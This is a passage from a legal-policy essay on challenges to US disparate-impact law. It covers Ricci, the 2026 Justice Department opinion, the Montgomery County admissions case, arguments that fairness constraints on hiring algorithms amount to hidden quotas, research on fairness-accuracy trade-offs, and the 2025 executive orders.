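Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Ricci* for four justices, saw no conflict between the bans on deliberate exclusion and on needless barriers, because both served the same end. In the early 1970s, one of the New Haven fire department's 107 officers was Black. She argued that an employer is obeying the law, not discriminating "because of" race, when it drops a test that it has good cause to think would fail the business-necessity standard. The white firefighters had no vested right to promotion, she wrote, and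 nobody had taken their places. She added that the equal-protection cases Kennedy drew on involved outright racial preferences, such as laying off white teachers to protect Black teachers with less seniority.

Justice Alito answered that New Haven's fear of liability may have been a pretext. Even the trial judge had accepted that a jury could find that officials sabotaged the exams to avoid angering a pastor politically allied with the mayor. Marcus finds that evidence convincing but points out that it does not answer Ginsburg's argument, which concerns employers who really are trying to comply.

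Ginsburg also quoted Richard Primus, a law professor and her former clerk, whose 2003 article in the *Harvard Law Review* explored the conflict before any court did. Primus wrote that "only a very uncompromising court" would hold the doctrine unconstitutional. That prediction may not hold for the present Court, and it is not an argument that such a court would be wrong. He raised a more substantial concern about the defense that Scalia later suggested. If courts limited disparate impact to catching hidden bigots, Primus argued, they would teach the public that racial inequality comes mainly from bad people acting now, when much of it comes from what he called "historically embedded hierarchies". Marcus replies that a law's symbolic value cannot justify actual discrimination.

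In a later article, *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), Primus argued that the doctrine could survive *Ricci*. It could not survive if *Ricci* were read to condemn any step an employer takes to narrow a racial gap. But the decision can also be read more narrowly, as turning on the presence of visible victims, the particular people who had studied for and taken the exam before the city discarded their results. Kennedy's emphasis on the candidates' expectations fits this narrower reading well, as does his statement that employers may consider race when designing a test.

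This debate depends on a distinction between a racial classification and a race-conscious aim. An employer that adds ten points to every Black applicant's score classifies people by race. An employer that picks whichever of two equally good tests has the smaller racial gap in scores has a racial aim, but every applicant takes the same test under the same rules. Kennedy had relied on this distinction in *Parents Involved* (2007), a case about school assignments, where he wrote that a school board could choose sites and draw attendance zones with diversity in mind, and that doing so would probably not trigger strict scrutiny.

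The distinction is real, but it doesn't fully answer Scalia. If an employer picked one of two equally good tests because more Black applicants would fail it, everyone would call it discrimination, even though all the applicants took the same test. Defenders therefore have to argue that choosing a rule to include people differs from choosing one to exclude them. That belief is natural, and Ginsburg's dissent depends on something like it. But a majority of the Court has held for decades that racial preferences get the same scrutiny whichever group they favour.

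### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department adopted much of Scalia's argument. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), written in response to a request from the chair of the EEOC, argues that the government may not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids it to do directly. Like Heriot, the office thinks nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact, so it regards liability for effects alone as "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate".

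The opinion condemns the EEOC's guidelines but not the statute, which it saves by reading it narrowly. The model is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court considered a section of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had amended to ban discriminatory results. The Court held that the section imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office reads Title VII the same way and sets three conditions for liability:

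- The business-necessity defence must be easy to meet. An employer has to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and diploma requirements are job related.
- The worker must identify the practice and, from the first filing, allege facts showing that it caused the gap.
- The worker must prove that an alternative would have a smaller impact and work just as well, at no greater cost. If the cost or the effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

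Workers can still use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and white workers and men can bring disparate-impact claims on the same terms as anyone else.

This is hard to defend as a reading of the 1991 Act. The Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" business necessity, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in the employer's favour. If the employer fails to do so, a worker can win without offering any alternative. Congress passed the Act to undo *Wards Cove*, yet even the test in *Wards Cove* was whether a practice served the employer's goals "in a significant way", which is a stricter standard than "convenient". A presumption that diploma requirements are job related would also have given Duke Power a good chance of winning *Griggs*. The office replies that Duke Power's history of segregation and the timing of its tests created a serious risk of intentional discrimination.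 That is a fair description of the facts, but the ruling in *Griggs* did not depend on that risk.

The opinion's third condition is also hard to reconcile with its position that even a race-neutral act is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer that adopts the worker's alternative to avoid liability does so because the alternative narrows a racial gap. The office treats refusing a costless alternative as a sign of bad intent. That explains why the refusal might count against the employer, but it doesn't explain why adopting the alternative would be lawful.

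*Callais* is the best reason to take the opinion seriously despite these problems, because in that case the present Court did to another civil-rights statute roughly what the office proposes for Title VII. On the day the opinion came out, a contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) called Scalia's question "primed for resolution".

Until a court agrees, the opinion has limited force. The Justice Department announced that businesses could use job-related tests "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because groups score differently, but Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) reminds employers that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that it binds only the EEOC. State-law claims also survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact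 Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC did act quickly on one part of the opinion. According to Epstein Becker Green, in June the agency rescinded its guidance on affirmative action, which the opinion had condemned for encouraging racial "goals and timetables".

Fourteen state attorneys general took the opposite position in September in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which calls disparate-impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and maintains that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite what Congress passed. Like Scalia, they note that the law can "smoke out" hidden discrimination, but they also defend it as a way to remove unjustified barriers that nobody intended, which is the use that Scalia and Marcus doubt. They are right about the limits of executive power, but those limits would not protect the doctrine from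 the Supreme Court. Because equal protection binds the states too, a broad enough ruling could invalidate state disparate-impact laws along with Title VII's disparate-impact provisions.

### The Montgomery County case

The next important ruling may come in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County*, which the Supreme Court agreed to hear on 19 October 2026. The case challenges admissions at four selective middle schools in Maryland. The Pacific Legal Foundation filed the suit in 2020 for a group of parents, who say the county designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans.

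ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the district began considering the poverty level of each applicant's current school about a decade ago. The share of Asian American students, many of whom attended more affluent schools, then fell. After the parents sued, the district dropped an extra exam and began choosing by lottery among students with high enough standardised test scores. Students from affluent schools need higher scores to enter. The district calls this "a colorblind lottery".

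The lower courts dismissed the case without deciding what the district had intended. Asian American students still won a larger share of places than their share of applicants, so the courts concluded that the policy had not harmed them. The Fourth Circuit relied on its earlier ruling about a selective high school in Virginia, another Pacific Legal Foundation case, which the Supreme Court had declined to review in 2024 over Alito's dissent. The question now is whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The parents argue that the Fourth Circuit's test would let a government set racial targets and meet them without ever having to justify its motives. As of October, ABC News expected the Court to hear arguments in the coming months.

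The Court could rule for the parents narrowly, by holding only that their suit may go forward. But if it also held that a neutral rule is suspect whenever officials chose it for its racial effect, the ruling would reach well beyond schools. Suppose New Haven had followed Bridgeport's example and given the oral exam more weight before its next round of promotions, partly to narrow the gap. Kennedy's opinion in *Ricci* appears to allow that under Title VII, since nobody would yet have taken the test. Under the broader rule, the city might have to satisfy strict scrutiny even if the new exam also picked better officers. Marcus would apply strict scrutiny only when race was the predominant motive. That would spare a city that mainly wanted a better exam, but a city that had studied its pass rates by race could find that motive hard to prove. Private employers would have less to fear at first,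 because the Constitution does not bind them directly. But courts could read Title VII's ban on disparate treatment the same way, much as Kennedy borrowed his Title VII standard in *Ricci* from equal-protection law.

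## The claim that it pushes algorithm builders toward quotas, and the 2025 orders

Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer and former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argues that software will let organisations adjust results by race where nobody can see it. New Haven, by contrast, had to throw out its firefighters' test scores in public, which is how the people who lost out came to sue. Baker made his argument in *Stealth Quotas*, an October 2022 essay in The Volokh Conspiracy about a privacy bill then before Congress and a White House blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights".

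### Baker's argument

Baker's premise is that nobody, including the engineers, can explain how a machine-learning model reaches its answers, so anyone who wants to know whether it discriminates has to look at its outputs. If those differ between groups, critics call the model biased, even when it accurately reflects existing differences. The engineers cannot remove the illegitimate factors because they cannot tell them from the legitimate ones. But they can retrain the model until the disparity disappears, either by using invented data in which the groups come out equal or by penalizing results that have the wrong demographics. Baker thinks this amounts to a quota.

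Baker adds that the vendor retrains the model before selling it, so the employer or university that buys it sees a product advertised as free of bias and cannot tell how much accuracy the vendor gave up. He suspects that most large institutions would rather not know, since they care more about avoiding discrimination charges than about having the best possible workforce. The person who would have got the job under the original model learns only that they were rejected by computer. *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions*, his 2024 sequel in The Volokh Conspiracy, compares this to a company that trains its promotion software to favour engineers who are good at softball. The finished model would pick the best engineers consistent with winning the softball tournament, without anyone having to mention softball.

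Both essays criticised bills in Congress. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee had approved by 53 votes to 2, would have made companies mitigate any disparate impact their algorithms had in housing, education, employment, health care, insurance or credit. It stalled, and in 2024 its backers proposed the American Privacy Rights Act, which included a similar provision. Baker's best points concern the drafting. The 2024 bill had no business-necessity defence. Both bills' bans on discrimination also had an exception for companies that were testing their systems to prevent discrimination or trying to "diversify" a pool of applicants, and an employer that had imposed a quota could have relied on that exception. But Baker also overstated how strict the 2024 bill was. It would have required companies to evaluate algorithms "to reduce the risk of" harm, whereas he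 wrote that a spreadsheet ranking lifeguard applicants by their swimming would have to be adjusted until minority applicants scored the same as everyone else.

A second version of the 2024 bill dropped most of the detail, and a third dropped all the provisions on algorithmic discrimination, as Baker reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust*. He had "no doubt" that committee members and staff were reading his posts and changing the bill in response, though he never learned which ones. The timing fits his claim, but he was describing his own influence, and the bill, which never became law, had many other opponents.

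### Twenty-three applicants

In the earlier example, an employer had 500 applicants from each of two groups, and its model selected 200 people from group A and 120 from group B. A builder following Baker's script would keep the total at 320 but give each group its own cut-off, a little above 70 for group A and a little below 70 for group B. The model would then select 177 people from group A and 143 from group B, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

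| Version of the model | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Same rule for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Group-specific cut-offs | 177 | 143 | 0.81 | No |
| Without employment gaps | 180 | 140 | 0.78 | Yes |

The separate cut-offs take interviews from 23 people in group A and give them to 23 people in group B with lower scores. Even if the swapped applicants succeeded at the average rates the employer had found above and below 70 (80% and 50%), it would expect only about seven fewer good workers among the 320. The true loss would be smaller because all 46 people scored close to 70. So Baker is right that the buyer might never detect the loss. The harm falls almost entirely on the 23 people in group A who lose interviews, and they have no way of finding out.

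The swap is also illegal. The 1991 ban on separate cut-offs, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" of an employment test by race. Congress was reacting to a practice the federal employment service had encouraged in the 1980s, which ranked each job-seeker's test score only against the scores of others of the same race. Disparate-impact law therefore cannot require the swap, and an employer that made it could be sued by the 23. Neither of Baker's long essays mentions this ban.

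The ban rebuts only part of his argument. It covers employment tests but not mortgages or college admissions, though other laws against intentional discrimination cover much of that ground. It is also unclear how the ban applies to a model that a vendor trained with a penalty for group gaps. Such a model might never receive anyone's race and would score every applicant by the same formula, so nobody would alter a result afterwards. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) report in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that scholars disagree about how the law should treat such methods. Some expect courts to see most of them as affirmative action, and others think they involve no racial classification.

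Removing the employment-gap input shifts a net 20 places, nearly as many as the quota does, so the two differ mainly in why applicants lose places. If employment gaps do not help predict performance, the applicants displaced by removing the input had an advantage unrelated to whether they could do the job. Applicants from group A who had taken a career break also gain from the change. The same reasoning applies to choosing whichever of two equally accurate models has the smaller racial gap, except that this choice is made because of the racial result, which is what troubled Scalia.

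Baker tends to treat these methods as the same because he defines disparate impact as any outcome in which benefits fail to reach a group "in proportion to its numbers in society". That is not the legal test. A model that selects 40% of the applicants from every group has no disparate impact, even if one group makes up a third of the population and only a tenth of the applicants. If the rates differ, the employer can still defend the model.

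Baker's point about incentives still holds despite the mistake, because a vendor may find it cheaper to sell a tool with a ratio of 0.81 than to help its customers defend 0.60 in court. He gives no figures on how many vendors do this. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the nearest real case. In June 2022 the federal government sued Meta, alleging that its software disproportionately showed housing ads for mostly Black postcodes to Black users and ads for mostly white postcodes to white users. Meta agreed to add a second system that rebalances the audience to better match the population eligible to see the ad. This is close to what Baker described, including the engineers adjusting outputs. But the government had accused Meta of intentional discrimination, and missing an ad is a smaller loss than missing a job.

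The same survey covered 75 state and federal bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024, 44 of them expressly aimed at AI bias, and found that the most common way of addressing such bias was to regulate a system's outputs. Baker was right about the direction legislators were taking, though this category includes bills that would only require companies to test or audit their systems.

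### Whether a smaller gap costs accuracy

Baker expected retrained models to be "less accurate, perhaps much less accurate". Computer scientists have since studied this extensively, mostly under the name "model multiplicity". Two models can each be right about 80% of people but wrong about different people, and one may make more of its mistakes at group B's expense. Training also involves random choices, such as which records the model learns from, so using the same method twice produces two different models. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, conclude that with some effort a company can "almost certainly" find a model as accurate as its current one with a smaller gap between groups.

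Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, tested how much developers could reduce disparities by training many models and choosing among them. They paired each of three public datasets, on lending, employment and mortgages, with each of three standard machine learning methods. For each pairing they trained 5,000 models on a sample of 3,000 people, then repeated this with 45 different samples. The gap between groups' selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. Picking the model with the smallest gap therefore usually lowered accuracy only slightly. In the worst case, one method on the mortgage data, it could lower accuracy by about 5%, and an employer or lender could reasonably say that such a model did not serve its purpose equally well.

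Lenders had complained that a duty to look for better models would never end, because they could always train another. In these experiments, after about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. The researchers estimated that computing for all their millions of models cost about $165. They warn that companies' results may differ. A real lender may train on millions of records, which would probably make its models more alike and leave less room for improvement.

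A gap can be narrowed only so far without making a model less accurate. If two groups differ in how often their members repay loans, the most accurate model will approve them at different rates, and closing the gap completely will make its predictions worse. Banks and colleagues, who want courts to strengthen disparate-impact law, accept this and add that better models may widen some gaps by picking up more of the existing inequality. So Baker is wrong that narrowing a gap has to reduce accuracy, but probably right that eliminating one often will. Under Title VII, unlike the bills he was fighting, an employer has to adopt an alternative only if it serves the employer's purpose.

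Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, start from the same black-box problem as Baker but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a hiring manager's mind is also a black box, and a worse one, because nobody can rerun it with one factor removed. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because thousands of managers had made the disputed decisions in their own ways, leaving no common practice to challenge. A model, by contrast, is a single practice, and a plaintiff's expert can retrain it without one input and measure what changes. A company that cannot explain its own model will also struggle to prove that the model is necessary.

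They also think people should worry less about quotas, because the inquiry would be based on measurable outputs. I doubt this would reassure Baker, since algorithm builders can easily aim for outputs that are easy to measure.

Their practical proposals would help him more. They want regulators to see results broken down by group, and researchers to be able to test hiring software with made-up applicants. Such tests would expose a model that secretly applied a lower cut-off to one race, though they could miss one that a vendor had trained with a penalty and that does not take race as an input. Kim and Eisler concede that few plaintiffs have won so far, because rejected applicants seldom know which software rejected them and cannot see how other applicants did.

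A company that finds a fairer model faces another risk. Banks and colleagues think courts could extend the reasoning of *Ricci* to an employer that retrains its software to narrow a racial gap. The Supreme Court's ruling in the Montgomery County case may affect how far that reasoning goes.

### The order of April 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), on 23 April 2025. It makes the quota argument without using the word "quota". According to the order, the doctrine "all but requires" people and businesses to take race into account and practise "racial balancing" to avoid ruinous lawsuits. "All but" makes this a claim about incentives, much like Heriot's. Two paragraphs later, the order drops this qualification and describes the liability as "mandating, rather than proscribing, discrimination". That is wrong as a statement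 of law, because Title VII has provided since 1964 that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and the 1991 ban on separate cut-offs forbids one obvious way of giving such treatment.

The order also describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that employers win most of the suits they defend. It cites no study of what employers do. It introduces its one quotation, on how to stop discrimination on the basis of race, with "As the Supreme Court put it", but the line comes from a part of Chief Justice Roberts's *Parents Involved* opinion that only three other justices joined. Justice Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote in the case, declined to join that part.

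Trump's 2025 order on disparate impact does not mention algorithms. In it, he complains that employers feel unable to use "bona fide job-oriented evaluations" when hiring. He told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, review their pending cases within 45 days, and begin repealing the Title VI regulations on discriminatory effects. He asked the attorney general whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. He also told the attorney general and the head of the EEOC to advise employers on opening jobs to people without college degrees, which the workers in *Griggs* might have welcomed, since they had challenged a high school diploma requirement.

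The order names none of the critics, so its resemblance to what Baker, Heriot and Scalia wrote is evidence only of a shared argument. VerBruggen's report came out too late to have influenced the order. Showing that any of the others influenced it would require a draft of the order or an account from someone who worked on the text.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, documented the influence in its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. The commissioners repeat Trump's sentence about racial balancing and cite in support Heriot's 2020 article, Scalia's concurrence, the dissents in *Inclusive Communities* and a 2024 article by Alison Somin of the Pacific Legal Foundation. They describe the order as "grounded in a long history of criticisms", but they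 wrote this sixteen months after it was issued.

### The order of December 2025 and Colorado's law

The claim about models appears in the 11 December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order gives the example of a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. This was a prediction, because the law had passed in 2024 but had not yet taken effect. The order also omits the word "unlawful" from the statute's definition of algorithmic discrimination as an unlawful differential treatment or impact. A model that an employer could defend under existing civil-rights law seems unlikely to have met that definition.

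The charge of "false results" is stronger than Baker's and fits fewer cases. It would apply if a vendor added ten points to every score in group B, because the scores would misstate what the model predicted, but not if the vendor switched to an equally accurate model. Colorado's law did include an exemption that Baker had attacked in the federal bills, for companies using AI to widen an applicant pool for diversity.

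Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs". He also told the FTC to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides such laws. Colorado had repealed its original statute by the time the FTC published its proposed policy on 1 July 2026, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (Spencer Fane, 2026) explains that the FTC instead targeted the replacement, which the agency believes exposes companies to much the same liability.

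According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's theory is that a company deceives its customers if it steers a model toward undisclosed objectives. But a company could then obey both the federal and state governments by disclosing what it had done, so the theory is a weak reason for striking down a state law. State Attorneys General (2026) also objected to the premise, telling the FTC that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug" and that models are not inherently unbiased.

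### What the orders changed

The administration could remove disparate-impact rules that existed only in regulations. The Justice Department removed its Title VI disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) reports that the federal consumer-finance bureau issued a final rule on 22 April 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. That rule depends on the bureau's reading of the statute, which a court could reject.

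The FTC's August policy is weaker. The commissioners voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims and loosened the terms of three past settlements. In the FTC's announcement, their chairman promised that the agency would "never" bring such claims again. But according to the policy statement's first footnote, it does not bind the agency or the public or override any state law, so a later commission could reverse it.

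Title VII remains in force, and private suits continue. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform, which many employers use, and was rejected every time, once in less than an hour. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate-impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. On 16 May 2025, about three weeks after Trump's first order, the judge gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim, and described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy" that applied to all of them. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.
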